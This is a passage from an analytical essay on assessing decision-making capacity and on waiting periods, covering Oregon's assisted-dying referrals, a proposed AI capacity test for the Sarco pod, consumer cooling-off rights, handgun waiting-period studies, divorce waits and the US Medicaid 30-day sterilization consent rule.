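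Charles Culver and Bernard Gert objected that doctors who use the scale confuse a patient's ability to decide with the rationality of the decision. They would rather have doctors admit that some patients they overrule are competent, then argue openly that the choice is irrational and harmful enough to justify overruling it. This is hard paternalism, but doctors at least don't present it as a finding about the patient's mind.

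Brock replied that whether people have capacity depends on what is at stake. Calling them able to decide means judging their abilities good enough for that particular decision, and the stakes of accepting a treatment can be very different from those of refusing it.

The result also looks less strange if the scale sets how much evidence an assessor needs, rather than how much ability the patient needs. A bank will accept a deposit from almost anyone but asks for identification before it lets someone empty an account, even though the customer's identity doesn't depend on the transaction. Likewise, a doctor who accepts the woman's "yes" after a brief talk has checked her capacity less thoroughly and hasn't shown that she has it. On this reading, an assessor who doubts her refusal should repeat the interview on another day, treat anything that may be impairing her thinking, and perhaps bring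 in a psychiatrist. If she still shows the four abilities, her refusal stands, however dangerous it is. This version is easier to defend, but it doesn't protect patients who agree to treatment without the capacity to do so.

Either version requires someone to judge which choice is riskier. An amputation is irreversible too, and this patient thinks losing her leg is worse than dying, so by her own values consenting may be the bigger risk. The scale also doesn't always favor treatment. The 27-year-old who wants to be sterilized would need to give stronger evidence of capacity to choose the operation than to choose to wait.

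### Depression and assisted dying in Oregon

Oregon's Death with Dignity Act lets doctors prescribe lethal drugs to terminally ill adults who are capable of making the decision. If either of the two doctors involved thinks a mental disorder may be impairing the patient's judgment, that doctor must refer the patient to a psychiatrist or psychologist. The patient cannot get the prescription until that specialist has ruled out impaired judgment.

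*Prevalence of depression and anxiety in patients requesting physicians' aid in dying* (Ganzini, Goy and Dobscha, 2008) reports interviews with 58 Oregonians who had asked a doctor for aid in dying or contacted an organization that assists people seeking it. Fifteen met the criteria for depression. Eighteen of the 58 received a prescription. Three of those 18 were depressed, and all three died by taking the drug within two months of the interview. No mental health professional had assessed the three before the study.

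The three cases differ. An elderly man reached the cutoff for depression on a questionnaire but wasn't diagnosed with it in a diagnostic interview. A middle-aged woman was diagnosed with depression in the interview and wouldn't complete a hopelessness scale because she had "trouble with the entire concept of hope". An older woman was treated after the interview, and a psychiatrist recorded that her depression had lifted before she died.

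The survey is good evidence that doctors sometimes prescribe to people whose depression nobody has examined. It doesn't show how often this happens across the state. Only 28% of the eligible people approached through the organization took part, and with three cases in eighteen, the true proportion could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 41%. The survey also doesn't show that any of the three lacked capacity. The researchers used a MacArthur interview to check that volunteers could consent to the research, and excluded nobody, but agreeing to an interview is a much smaller decision than ending one's life.

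Depression and incapacity only partly overlap. *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research* describes a study of 92 inpatients with major depression, 22 of whom had an impairment in understanding, appreciation or reasoning. Yet in a survey that Ganzini and colleagues cite, 58% of 290 American forensic psychiatrists thought major depression should automatically disqualify a person from assisted suicide. Ganzini and colleagues themselves would give the most weight to whether the patient has a disorder such as depression, because it is hard to tell whether the disorder is affecting the decision. Only 6% of Oregon psychiatrists felt very confident that they could tell this from a single evaluation.

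Their worry has some merit, because a depressed person might pass every part of the interview and still be unable to see that the remaining months could be worth living. But an automatic bar would wrongly block people whose depression has little to do with their request. Of the fifteen depressed participants, seven said depression had played no part in their request, and six said it had influenced them somewhat or strongly. An examination by a specialist would be more proportionate than automatic refusal.

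Such examinations are now very rare. Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Death with Dignity Act 2025 Data Summary* (2026) records that doctors referred two legally qualified patients for psychological or psychiatric evaluation in 2025, when 637 people received prescriptions. From 1998 to 2023, doctors referred 2.7% of the patients who died from taking the drugs, compared with 1% in 2024.

The count of two leaves out people who never qualified, either because a specialist found them unfit to decide or because a doctor turned them away without a referral. It therefore doesn't measure how many people the safeguard stopped, but it does show that almost everyone who receives a prescription does so without a specialist's assessment. Even if only 4% of recipients were depressed, the bottom of the range from the 2008 survey, that would be about 25 people in 2025. Doctors may have examined some of them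 carefully and seen no reason for a referral, but the state's figures give no way to check.

### An AI test of capacity

Philip Nitschke, an Australian doctor who campaigns for assisted dying, wants software to take over the assessment. He designed the Sarco, a capsule in which a person can end their own life. *The inventor of the 'suicide pod' says AI should decide* (Farrant, 2026) reports that in Nitschke's plan, the person would talk to an avatar and the AI system would judge whether they had capacity. If they passed, they would have 24 hours to activate the capsule before needing to retake the test. Nitschke says early versions are running, but nobody has independently validated them. For now, he hopes to use them alongside psychiatrists' assessments.

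Nitschke complains that "the same patient, seeing three different psychiatrists, gets four different answers". That is a fair criticism of unstructured judgments, but structured interviews already remove much of the inconsistency. An AI system could be even more consistent and still make the same mistake every time, for example by judging everyone who speaks calmly and fluently able to decide. To check for this, researchers would have to compare its judgments with those of several careful human assessors, and include people with depression, early dementia and mania among the test cases. The 24-hour permission would need its own justification, since a person's capacity can change within a day.

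Nitschke concedes that the software may be biased, and says he has found no psychiatrist who thinks it is a good idea. Van Kolfschooten's *The Sarco suicide pod and beyond* (University of Amsterdam, 2024) discusses evaluating euthanasia requests as a possible use of AI and calls for clear international guidelines. More modestly, researchers at the University of Oxford are developing an app called COMPASS to standardize capacity assessments under the Mental Capacity Act. They say these assessments are usually short, poorly documented and highly variable.

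## Cooling-off periods: what a delay does and when it pays

An assessor could interview the email user at one in the morning and find nothing wrong, because the user knows that the letters and photographs will be gone for good and can explain why they want this. A delay can prevent this mistake without anyone having to judge the user's mind, because the user will either repeat the request in the morning or drop it.

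Lawmakers often use "cooling-off period" for both waiting periods and rights to withdraw. In some American states, a person who buys a handgun has to wait several days to collect it. With a right to withdraw, a customer who signs a contract for a new kitchen on Monday can cancel it on Wednesday.

An irreversible act needs a delay beforehand, because a right to withdraw is no use afterwards. A kitchen firm can return a deposit, but a sterilization can't be undone by cancelling the agreement. The same limit applies to some ordinary purchases. Under European Union law, consumers may withdraw from most online contracts within 14 days, but they lose that right if they agreed that a service should start at once and the trader has finished it.

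When an email provider keeps a "deleted" account recoverable for thirty days, the user appears to have a right to withdraw, but only because the provider has postponed the deletion. The default then matters. If the user does nothing, the provider deletes the account, whereas if it had asked the user to confirm the next day, it would keep the account unless the user replied to confirm.

### Three things a delay can do

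Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Cooling-off periods in Victoria* lists three justifications for cooling-off rules: high-pressure selling, short-sighted or emotional decisions, and lack of information. A delay can get a person away from someone else's pressure, let strong emotions pass, or give them time to learn more.

Door-to-door selling involved all three problems. *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern, 2014) quotes from the US Federal Trade Commission's 1971 hearings on the subject. A newspaper editor testified that a housewife would think it crazy to spend $450 on pots and pans, but that a salesman could wear her down until she bought them just to be rid of him. She couldn't walk away as she could in a shop, because he was in her home. She also had no way to compare his prices with other sellers' until he left.

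A delay does these things only under three conditions. The hot state must end before the delay does. The person must be able to learn something useful in the time available, which is doubtful if nobody tells them what to look for. And the wait must separate them from whoever is pressuring them. The housewife is free of the salesman once he leaves, but a woman whose husband wants her to be sterilized goes home to him, so a longer wait gives him more time to pressure her.

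### Misjudging one's later self

Much of the case for waiting rests on the idea that strong feelings are brief. *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) takes this idea from the economist George Loewenstein, who wrote in 1996 about "visceral" influences on behavior, such as anger and suicidal impulses. It also cites a study by Card and Dahl, who found that domestic violence rose by 10% when the local professional football team lost a game it was expected to win. The anger behind those assaults had little to do with the victims, and much of it had presumably passed within a day or two.

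People also make this kind of mistake when they are calm. They usually know which way their tastes will change but underestimate how far, a tendency called projection bias. *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders* (Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang, 2007) found that customers were 3.95 percent more likely to return cold-weather clothing if the temperature was 30°F lower on the day they ordered it. If they had judged their future needs well, the temperature that day should not have affected returns.

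The effect is small. If, hypothetically, 100 in every 1,000 orders were normally returned, about 104 would be returned after the colder day. But weather is a weak influence compared with rage or despair, and it still measurably affected what people bought and regretted. Larger purchases follow a similar pattern. *Projection Bias in the Car and Housing Markets* (NBER, 2012) reports that Americans are more likely to buy a convertible when it is warm and a four-wheel drive after a snowstorm, and that they pay more in hot weather for a house with a swimming pool.

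These findings suggest that asking "are you sure?" on the spot is a poor safeguard against hot states, because the person answers in the same state that produced the request. They also show that a delay can be too short. A customer who orders a coat in a cold week will probably still be cold the next morning. P's manic episodes last for months, so a three-day wait before he could sell his car would do little to protect him.

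### A test for whether a delay pays

A little arithmetic helps in comparing delays, though it is only an illustration. Suppose everyone who makes a certain request has to wait. A share r of them change their minds during the delay, and each is spared a loss L. Averaged over everyone who asks, the gain is r × L. The delay defeats the wish of another share b, perhaps because the chance has gone by the time it ends, and each of these people loses D. That costs b × D on average. Everyone also bears some burden from waiting, such as worry or a second trip, which averages c. The delay pays when

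rL > bD + c.

In this example with invented numbers, a large group of people ask to delete their email accounts permanently, and the provider makes them wait overnight. Deleting an account by mistake costs a person $500. Some people need the account gone quickly, for instance because a former partner has guessed the password, and failing to delete it in time costs them $1,000. During the wait, 10% of the group change their minds and avoid a mistaken deletion, while 1% don't get their accounts deleted in time. The inconvenience costs an average of $5 per person. The delay saves 0.10 × $500 = $50 per person and costs 0.01 × $1,000 + $5 = $15, so it pays.

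If the wait is a month, a few more people change their minds, which raises r to 13%, but b rises to 5% and c to $30. The gain is $65 and the cost is $80, so the delay no longer pays. For a week, r is 12%, b is 2% and c is $15, so the gain is $60 and the cost is $35. A week is better than no delay but worse than one night, because the six extra days add $10 of benefit and $20 of cost. A legislator who compares a week only with no delay will make people wait too long.

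L is the hardest quantity to measure, because some people who change their minds were right the first time. They may lose their nerve, or a relative may talk them out of it. If a quarter of those who withdraw lose $500 by withdrawing and the rest gain $500, L averages only $250. The overnight wait is still worthwhile, with a benefit of $25 against a cost of $15, but the week-long wait no longer is, with a benefit of $30 against a cost of $35. A researcher can therefore measure r by counting the people who drop out during a delay, but that count is little evidence of whether the delay helped them.

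D is twice L in the example, roughly the ratio in Dworkin's maxim about two men ruining themselves. Anyone who thinks obstructing a settled wish is much worse than this ratio implies can raise D, and will favor shorter delays.

### Why few people withdraw from a purchase

For a right to withdraw, b and c are normally close to zero, because customers who are happy with their decision don't have to do anything. Even a tiny r could then justify the rule, and in practice r is very small.

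In the best-known American example, anyone who sells goods or services worth $25 or more door to door must tell buyers, orally and in writing, that they can cancel within three business days (Federal Trade Commission, 1995). If a buyer cancels, the seller has ten business days to refund the money. Other American laws give a similar right to people who join a gym or have work done on their homes.

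In 2010 Sovern's research assistants telephoned 1,875 businesses that they thought had to offer a three-day right to cancel. The 200 that answered questions were 175 home-improvement contractors and 25 gyms. Door-to-door sellers had become too rare to survey. Among the 155 businesses that gave customers written notice of the right, 35% said nobody ever cancelled within three days and another 29% said fewer than 1% did. Only 3% reported that a tenth or more cancelled. By comparison, shops took back nearly 9% of their sales in 2012, though their customers had a chance to try their purchases before returning them.

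The survey has obvious weaknesses, because nine in ten businesses would not take part, and those that did are probably more scrupulous and give their customers less reason to cancel. But a survey of more than 1,400 consumers for the Federal Trade Commission in 1981 also found nobody who had used the three-day rule. Most buyers were satisfied, and about 82% had not received the goods when the three days ended, so they had no new information to act on. Among the few dissatisfied buyers, 27% said they had done nothing because they didn't want to offend the salesperson, and 19% said it was too much trouble.

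Some customers don't know they have the right to cancel. In Sovern's survey, 53% of the sellers who relied on the written notice alone said customers never cancelled, compared with 27% of those who also mentioned the right aloud. One seller explained that "psychologically you may induce a cancellation" by bringing it up. The sellers chose whether to mention it, so this wasn't an experiment, but staying silent probably reduced cancellations.

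Knowing about the right to cancel is often not enough to make people use it, because they grow attached to what they have. Sovern describes an experiment in which researchers randomly gave people either a coffee mug or a candy bar, then offered them a swap. About half should have wanted to trade, but around nine in ten kept what they had. A buyer who has signed for a kitchen may already think of it as theirs before any of it is delivered.

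Paul Harrison and Josh Newton of Deakin University in Australia tested how 759 consumers responded to cooling-off rights and to an alternative in which customers must opt in. In Consumer Action Law Centre's *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work*, Harrison says the existing right fails because it begins only after the customer has signed or taken ownership. Customers with a cooling-off right almost never cancelled, even when they would have been better off doing so, according to The New Daily's *Telemarketers are using cooling-off periods against us* (2016). Salespeople also used the right to close deals, since customers have less reason to hesitate if they can supposedly always back out. Under an opt-in rule, the sale doesn't go through unless the customer confirms it, and the salesperson can't use the right to cancel as a selling point.

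The right to cancel may help customers even if few of them use it. In Marketplace's *Cooling off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024), Sovern says that businesses may be offering better deals because they know customers can cancel. He also says the right costs firms very little, and more than four-fifths of the sellers who answered his question about cost agreed. But if customers almost never cancel, sellers have little reason to behave better to avoid cancellations.

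The European version removes some of these obstacles. For goods, the 14 days normally run from delivery, so customers can see what they have bought before deciding whether to keep it. Since June 2026, traders who sell through a website or app have also had to provide an online withdrawal function, which lets customers cancel in a couple of clicks. This should help people who want to cancel but find it a nuisance. It will probably do less for those who have grown attached to the purchase or who never reconsider it.

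### Handgun waiting periods

A waiting period before a handgun purchase can prevent something irreversible. American states have introduced and repealed such waiting periods many times, so researchers can compare the change in deaths in states that altered their laws with the change in other states over the same years.

Luca and colleagues estimated the effect of waiting periods for gun purchases using every change in state law from 1970 to 2014. The waits were typically two to seven days, and they reduced gun homicides by an estimated 17% or so and gun suicides by 7 to 11%. The researchers also studied the Brady Act, a federal law that imposed a five-day wait from 1994 to 1998. Because it forced 19 states to adopt a wait they had not chosen, the results are less likely to reflect whatever makes a state want such a law. The estimated reduction was again 17% for gun homicides, and it was 6%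 for gun suicides. The suicide result was less secure because it did not hold up when the researchers allowed each state its own long-term trend.

Other researchers have mostly found the reverse, with a consistent effect on suicide and a doubtful one on homicide. *Looking Down the Barrel of a Loaded Gun*, by Edwards, Nesson and colleagues, covers 1990 to 2013 and finds that waiting periods made no significant difference to homicides. The researchers had reason to expect this, because most criminals report getting their guns by theft, from friends and family, or through private sales, where a dealer's waiting period doesn't apply.

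Donohue, Cai and Ravi (2023), in *Age and Suicide Impulsivity*, identified a flaw in the usual method, which sometimes compares a state that has just changed its law with states that changed theirs earlier. If the law works differently in different states, or its effect grows over time, the earlier states are a poor guide to what would have happened without the change. On their data, the usual method estimated a 7% fall in gun suicides. When they compared each state only with states whose laws had stayed the same, the estimate was 3.3%.

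Arnold and Priestley (2025) estimate that mandatory waiting periods for gun purchases lower suicide rates by about 5%, according to ICPSR's summary, *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates*. *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S* (Hadah, Compta and Saffouri, 2026) uses six decades of county records and reports the largest estimate in the table below.

| Study | Period | Change in gun suicides | Change in homicides |
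|---|---|---|---|
| Luca and colleagues | 1970–2014 | 7 to 11% fewer | 17% fewer with guns |
| Edwards and colleagues | 1990–2013 | about 3% fewer | none that was significant |
| Donohue and colleagues | 1987–2019 | 3.3% fewer | not studied |
| Arnold and Priestley, as summarized by ICPSR | not given | about 5% fewer | not studied |
| Hadah and colleagues | 1959–2019 | 12% fewer | not studied |

The 12% estimate warrants caution. In a 2025 version of the paper, Hadah and Compta (2021, revised 2025) estimated an overall effect about half as large, and it was not statistically significant. The newer figures are also hard to reconcile. Hadah and colleagues report 14.4 fewer gun suicides per 100,000 white people but only 0.92 fewer per 100,000 people overall, although most Americans are white. When states repealed their waiting periods, suicides by other methods rose by 12.6% and gun suicides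 by only 4.5%, which is odd if they worked by keeping people away from guns.

The findings on age also conflict. Donohue and colleagues found a 6.1% fall among people aged 21 to 34 and no significant effect on older adults, which they took as a sign that suicide is more impulsive among the young. Hadah and colleagues found by far the largest effect in people over 55. But in their data on repeals, gun suicides in that age group fell after the waiting periods ended.

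RAND's *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020) finds moderate evidence that waiting periods reduce homicides and gun suicides. That rating seems about right for suicide, where the most likely effect is a reduction of a few percent. It looks generous for homicide, because two careful studies of much the same laws reached sharply different results.

A delay is well suited to preventing suicide because the crisis is often short. Edwards and colleagues cite research showing that some people attempt suicide within hours of first thinking of it, that many of the guns used were bought recently, and that most people who survive a nearly fatal attempt later die of something else. A person who gets through the crisis without a gun may well not attempt suicide later. Neither Edwards and colleagues nor Donohue and colleagues found that people turned to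 other methods, although some estimates by Luca and colleagues suggest that a few did. The handgun results are weak evidence about mandatory waits before sterilization or assisted dying, because people have usually held those wishes for much longer.

A delay also fails if people can easily avoid it. Arnold and Priestley found the largest effect in counties at least 50 miles from a state without a waiting period, presumably because buyers closer to the border could drive across it.

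NRA-ILA's *Waiting Periods* (2019), from the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, argues that the waits have no effect on crime or suicide and only inconvenience law-abiding owners. The claim about suicide is now hard to defend. The complaint about inconvenience is fair, since nearly all buyers bear the burden c and few of them are in a crisis. But for most buyers, c is a few days' wait and perhaps another trip to the shop, which is small compared with L, the loss of a life.

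A more serious worry is that some buyers, who belong in b, need a gun at once for protection. Armed With Reason's *Research Rewind* quotes a Californian study that found no homicides among first-time handgun buyers during the state's ten-day wait. This suggests that few such buyers are in immediate danger of being killed, though the finding doesn't cover injuries or fear.

Some of the benefit may come from people who end up not buying a gun. After the Sandy Hook school shooting in 2012, Americans rushed to buy guns because they expected tighter laws. Christoph Koenig and David Schindler found that handgun sales were 7 to 8% lower and homicide rates 2% lower in states with purchase delays, according to Salon's *States that implemented gun control laws after Sandy Hook shooting had lower homicide rates* (2021). Some of the missing buyers had probably changed their minds, but others may have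 been put off by the inconvenience of the procedure.

### Waiting before choosing

Experiments can show more directly whether time to think changes what people choose. Imas, Kuhn and Mironova (2022), in *Waiting to Choose*, ran several, including a field study in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Participants chose between rewards that would arrive at different times. Those who had to wait between learning the options and choosing made substantially less short-sighted choices.

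Another possible explanation is that a wait moves temptation further away. Most people find it easier to be patient about next month than about today, so a person who plans ahead may choose more patiently without having thought any harder. Imas and colleagues compared the waiting periods with choices that people made in advance about later dates, and the waiting periods had the larger effect. This suggests that deliberation is the cause, and that a delay may help even someone who was never in a hot state. But the more patient choice isn't always the better one, since a hungry person may have good reason to take a smaller reward today.

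### Waiting to divorce

For years, South Korean couples who agreed to divorce could do so on the spot for about ten dollars, according to the South China Morning Post's *Great divide*. Divorces rose from 68,300 in 1995 to 157,100 in 2003. Starting in 2004, local courts began to require a wait between filing and the final decree, and the requirement later became national law. Because the courts started at different times, researchers could compare places with and without the wait. *The Impact of a Mandatory Cooling-off Period on Divorce* (Lee, 2013) found that the wait significantly reduced the divorce rate.

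Wie and Kim (2015), in *Between Calm and Passion*, show that the reduction came from more couples cancelling their divorce filings before they became final. Couples still filed as often as before, so the wait did not simply deter people from applying, as it may have done with handguns. The increase in cancellations is what one would expect if some of the filings were rash.

The same result would appear if one spouse wore the other down. The *South China Morning Post* calls the quick divorce the easiest way out for women trapped in unhappy marriages. A customer is away from the salesman during a cooling-off period, but a wife may still be living with her husband. Some of the couples who withdrew had doubtless reconciled and were glad of it, but the court figures don't distinguish them from couples in which the wife gave up.

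China introduced a similar wait in its Civil Code for couples who divorce by registering with the authorities rather than going to court. Zhang and Zhang find that registered divorces and the overall divorce rate both fell, but they criticize the rule for restricting the freedom to divorce too much. Either spouse can withdraw the application during the first thirty days. Both must then appear in person within another thirty days to collect the certificate, or the application lapses. A wife whose husband changes his mind or doesn't turn up has to start again or take him to court, even if she is sure of her decision.

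## The 30-day wait before publicly funded sterilization in the United States

Whether the 27-year-old has to wait for her sterilization depends largely on who pays for it. With private insurance, she could decide and have the operation on the same day in most states. If she has Medicaid, the public insurance program for Americans with low incomes, she must sign a federal consent form and then wait at least 30 days.

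### Forced sterilization and the federal response

Indiana passed the first American law allowing forced sterilization in 1907, and 29 other states followed over the next thirty years, according to *Permanent Contraception and the Federal Consent Process* (Cox Bauer, Anschutz and colleagues, 2024). Relias Media's *A Tubal Sterilization Knowledge and Decision Aid Support Tool* reports that state programs performed more than 60,000 forced sterilizations between 1909 and 1979. These operations disproportionately affected immigrants, working-class people and people of color.

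Doctors abused their position outside these programs too. The National Health Law Program's *Information Collection Request on Consent for Sterilization Form* (2022), a letter to the federal government that dozens of other organizations signed, describes women whose doctors sterilized them without their knowledge during labor or under anesthesia. Others never learned that the operation was permanent. Native American, immigrant and poor women faced threats of deportation, or of losing their benefits, medical care or children, if they refused.

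In 1973 a federally funded clinic in Montgomery, Alabama, arranged the sterilization of two Black sisters, Minnie Lee and Mary Alice Relf, who were 14 and 12. Their mother, who could not read, had marked the consent form with an X, believing the girls would get contraceptive injections. The lawsuit that followed was *Relf v. Weinberger*. The Office of Population Affairs, the federal agency responsible for the current consent form, traces today's rules to that case in its *Supporting Statement Part A for Information Collection Requirements* (2025).

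A wait would probably not have protected the Relf sisters, because their mother would still have misunderstood the form a month later. They needed a minimum age for sterilization and someone to explain the operation to their mother. The federal rules of the 1970s provided for both and added a waiting period, which the government lengthened from 72 hours to 30 days in 1978.

### The rule and its exceptions

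*Sterilization of a mentally competent individual aged 21 or older* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010) makes the rule a condition of federal payment for Medicaid patients. A similar rule applies to federally funded family planning programs. A hospital that gets a date wrong may have to pay for the operation, so it has a strong reason to turn a patient away when the paperwork is in doubt.

The patient must be at least 21 when she signs, and the government will not pay to sterilize people living in institutions or, with narrow exceptions, people whom a court has declared mentally incompetent. The Medicaid regulation headed *Informed consent* requires someone to explain to her orally the operation, its risks and benefits, and other methods of birth control, and to tell her to regard sterilization as irreversible. They must also tell her that she can change her mind at any time without losing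 her benefits, an obvious response to the threats of the 1970s. She may bring a witness of her choice. Clinics must follow any extra consent rules in state law, except a requirement that her husband agree.

A patient may not give consent during labor or childbirth, while seeking or having an abortion, or while alcohol or another substance affects her awareness. These bans directly rule out consent given in temporary states that could distort her judgment, without relying on the 30-day wait.

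A woman must sign the consent form at least 30 days, and at most 180 days, before the operation. Like the Medicaid version of the rule, the family planning version (eCFR's *Sterilization of a mentally competent individual aged 21 or older*) shortens the minimum wait to 72 hours if she gives birth prematurely or needs emergency abdominal surgery. For a premature birth, she must also have signed at least 30 days before her due date.

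Suppose a woman's baby is due on July 1 and she signs the consent form on May 25, 37 days earlier. If she gives birth on June 5, more than three weeks early, she can have the operation under the exception for premature delivery. If she gives birth on June 17, only 23 days have passed since she signed, and doctors don't usually call a birth at 38 weeks premature. Unless her state defines "premature" more broadly, she must wait until June 24, when she will probably be at home with a newborn.

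The government has hardly changed these rules since 1978. The form printed in the regulations still mentions A.F.D.C., a welfare program that Congress abolished in 1996. In January 2025 the Office of Population Affairs renewed the form without changes and said it planned to update the regulations within a year. But the 30 days, the 180 days and the 72-hour exception were still in force in late August 2026, according to CustomsMobile's *Appendix to Subpart F of Part 441*, a copy of the federal text. Center for Reproductive Rights' *Trump administration releases the long overdue 2026 Unified Agenda* (2026) does not include sterilization consent among the planned federal rules it describes, though its list is incomplete. There was no sign of a change by December 2026.

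### Women who ask and go without

The wait causes the most trouble around childbirth. Over half of American sterilizations take place in the days after a birth, when the patient is already in the hospital and the surgery is easier. *Neighbourhood socioeconomic position, prenatal care and fulfilment of postpartum permanent contraception* points out that, to qualify, a woman on Medicaid must have signed the consent form during her prenatal care. A woman who starts that care late, or decides late, misses the deadline.

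Cox Bauer and colleagues cite a study in which about 50 to 60% of women with Medicaid who wanted the operation after giving birth had it before leaving the hospital, compared with 60 to 80% of women with private insurance. The wait can't explain the whole gap. Many privately insured women also go without the operation, because operating rooms are full, a hospital has religious objections or a doctor talks them out of it. *Contraception Use in Patients With Unfulfilled Permanent Postpartum Contraception Requests* reports that 132 of 223 women had the operation. Those who did not were more often on Medicaid, but they also weighed more on average, which can make surgery harder. Still, in another study that Cox Bauer and colleagues cite, where the Medicaid process was not a factor, almost 90% of requests went ahead.

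A study reported by The Hospitalist comes closer to isolating the effect of the paperwork. Taylor Hahn, a doctor at Indiana University, and her colleagues followed 334 women who had asked for sterilization immediately after giving birth, of whom 173 (52%) had the operation. For about 61 of the other 161 (38%), or 18% of everyone who asked, the main reason they did not have it was a problem with the Medicaid form. Some of these women may have had a missing or incomplete form rather than an unfinished 30-day wait. Only six of the 161 had the operation in the next three months.

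One reason is that Medicaid coverage for pregnancy used to end 60 days after the birth, at about the time the uterus has shrunk enough for the later operation. By May 2024, 47 states had extended the coverage to a year. That should help, but patients may still struggle to arrange childcare or a second week off work.

Some women had to wait much longer during the pandemic. *Outcomes for Women Denied Postpartum Tubal Ligation During the Initial COVID-19 Surge* describes 45 patients who could not have the operation after giving birth. Of the 35 whose records covered the next eighteen months, 12 had been sterilized and 17 were still waiting, together 83%, while 6 no longer wanted the operation. These women had presumably thought about it before the birth, and some may already have waited the 30 days, so people asking for the first time might change their minds more often.

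Studies suggest that women whose requests for sterilization go unfulfilled may become pregnant at twice the rate of women who never asked for it. According to Cox Bauer and colleagues, a 2013 model by Sonya Borrero and colleagues estimated that there are more than 62,000 unfulfilled requests a year nationwide, leading to 19,000 unintended births and 10,000 abortions at a cost of $215 million.

Those totals depend on a high pregnancy rate of about 47% (29,000 pregnancies among 62,000 women). The cost is roughly $11,000 per birth. The true figures would be much lower if many of the women use an implant or an IUD instead, since these work about as well as sterilization. They would also be lower if some of the women had changed their minds. The model is best read as an estimate of what better access to the operation might save, and ending the wait would achieve only part of that.

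### The consent form

Any benefit of the wait is smaller if the patient doesn't understand the form she has signed. The form is written at a ninth-grade level, while the average American reads at a seventh- or eighth-grade level and the American Medical Association recommends a sixth-grade level for patients. Consent forms are often hard to understand, but this is an extreme case because patients most need to understand that the operation is permanent.

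The National Health Law Program describes a randomized trial in which Nikki Zite and Lorraine Wallace tested a simpler version of the federal consent form. Women who read it understood better that sterilization is permanent, that the form has time limits, and that some reversible methods are just as effective. Given the choice, 94% preferred it. The trial came out in 2011, and the government still uses the old wording.

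A decision aid may do more. *A Decision Aid to Support Tubal Sterilization Decision-Making Among Pregnant Women* reports a randomized trial of a website for pregnant women on Medicaid. Those who used it scored 20.8 percentage points higher on a knowledge test than those who received only usual care, compared with an average gain of 12 points for decision aids elsewhere. They also felt somewhat less torn about the decision. The gain in knowledge held across age groups, education levels and ethnic groups, and among women who had already talked to a doctor about sterilization.

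### How many women regret it

The best-known evidence on regret comes from the U.S. Collaborative Review of Sterilization (CREST), which followed women for up to 14 years. *Robot-Assisted Tubal Reanastomosis after Sterilization* reports that 20.3% of women sterilized at 30 or younger came to regret it, compared with 5.9% of those sterilized later. According to the review, the women were not a representative sample. Regret was also more common among women who had few children at the time, and among those who later wanted a child with a new partner.

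Cox Bauer and colleagues estimate that only 2 to 3% of women regret sterilization, and they consider the subject overemphasized. Their figure is hard to reconcile with CREST, where even the older women had twice that rate of regret. Part of the difference may come from how long researchers followed the women and what they counted as regret, since wishing one had waited is much milder than seeking a reversal. For a woman of 27, the higher CREST figure is more relevant. With the invented scores in the section on informed consent, a one-in-five chance of lasting regret was enough to make the operation the worse choice.

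This is a good reason to tell her the figure, but a poor one for making her wait a month. Much of the regret in CREST built up over years, as marriages ended and new ones began. A woman cannot learn in 30 days whom she will be living with at 35, so the wait can only help those who would change their minds within the month.

### Whether the wait itself does any good

No study appears to have shown that the 30-day wait reduces regret or coercion. A direct test would compare similar women who did and did not have to wait, and ask them years later about regret and coercion. The CREST figures contain no such comparison, and Cox Bauer and colleagues say there is no evidence for choosing 30 days over any other period.

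The most useful hints come from patients. For *Postpartum Patient Perspectives on the US Medicaid Waiting Period for Permanent Contraception*, Hartheimer, Bullington and colleagues interviewed 81 women who had recently given birth at four city hospitals and had wanted to be sterilized. They analyzed the interviews with the 56 who were subject to a wait because they had Medicaid or lived in California, where state law also imposes a wait on privately insured patients. Fifteen of the 56 changed their minds. One woman had taken the operation lightly because her mother had had it, until the 30-day period made her think "maybe I need to take this more seriously".

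For her, the delay seems to have worked as its designers hoped. But the fifteen can't be turned into a rate, because the researchers chose a mix of women who had and had not had the operation. Some would surely have changed their minds anyway in the last months of a pregnancy. One participant who still wanted the operation thought a longer wait could create doubts a woman would not otherwise have.

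Most of the evidence on coercion concerns abuses that happened despite the rules. California's state auditor examined 144 sterilizations of women in prison and found that at least 39 lacked lawful consent. In the late 2010s, judges in Tennessee and Oklahoma offered shorter sentences to defendants with drug problems who agreed to be sterilized. In 2020, women held at an immigration detention center in Georgia alleged that doctors had performed hysterectomies on them without proper consent.

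The National Health Law Program cites these cases to show that protection is still necessary. They do show that, but not that a wait provides it, because a prisoner is still in prison after 30 days and a defendant still wants the shorter sentence. A delay works better against a doctor who presents the form during labor in a pile of other papers, a danger that one of the women Hartheimer and colleagues interviewed raised. But the ban on consent during labor already covers that case, and the wait mainly makes the ban harder to evade by backdating a signature a few hours.

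Patients can also face pressure not to be sterilized. In a survey of 1,400 Americans, *Healthcare Provider-Based Contraceptive Coercion* found that 31% had felt pushed by a health care provider toward using contraception and 15% had felt pushed away from it. The figures cover every method, so they are weak evidence of how common either kind of pressure is in sterilization. But a doctor who would rather not sterilize a young woman can use the paperwork as an excuse.

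### Repeal, shorten or keep

Cox Bauer and colleagues want to abolish the wait. They consider it paternalistic and arbitrary, but their main objection is that it applies to poor women and not to those with private insurance. This objection is strong because Medicaid patients should not have to wait a month unless waiting protects people, in which case the privately insured deserve the same protection. A defender can answer that the safeguard should focus on the poor because they suffered most of the abuses. That history justifies extra protection against pressure from doctors and officials, but not the assumption that poor women need longer to think.

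In *Updated recommendations for updating the federal sterilization consent policy and process* (2023), the Coalition to Expand Contraceptive Access (CECA) asks the government to cut the wait from 30 days to 72 hours, make the consent form valid for a year, lower the minimum age to 18 and allow women to consent when they have an abortion. It also wants the form to recognize supported decision-making, in which a disabled person chooses someone to help them understand the decision but still makes it themselves.

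A letter from the National Health Law Program defends the consent policy as a "much-needed protection" and asks only for a better form. The two camps are closer than this suggests, since CECA and the main American professional body for obstetricians also signed the letter. It was a response to a consultation about the form, which has to match the existing regulation. The signatories defend having a safeguard but offer almost no argument for 30 days in particular.

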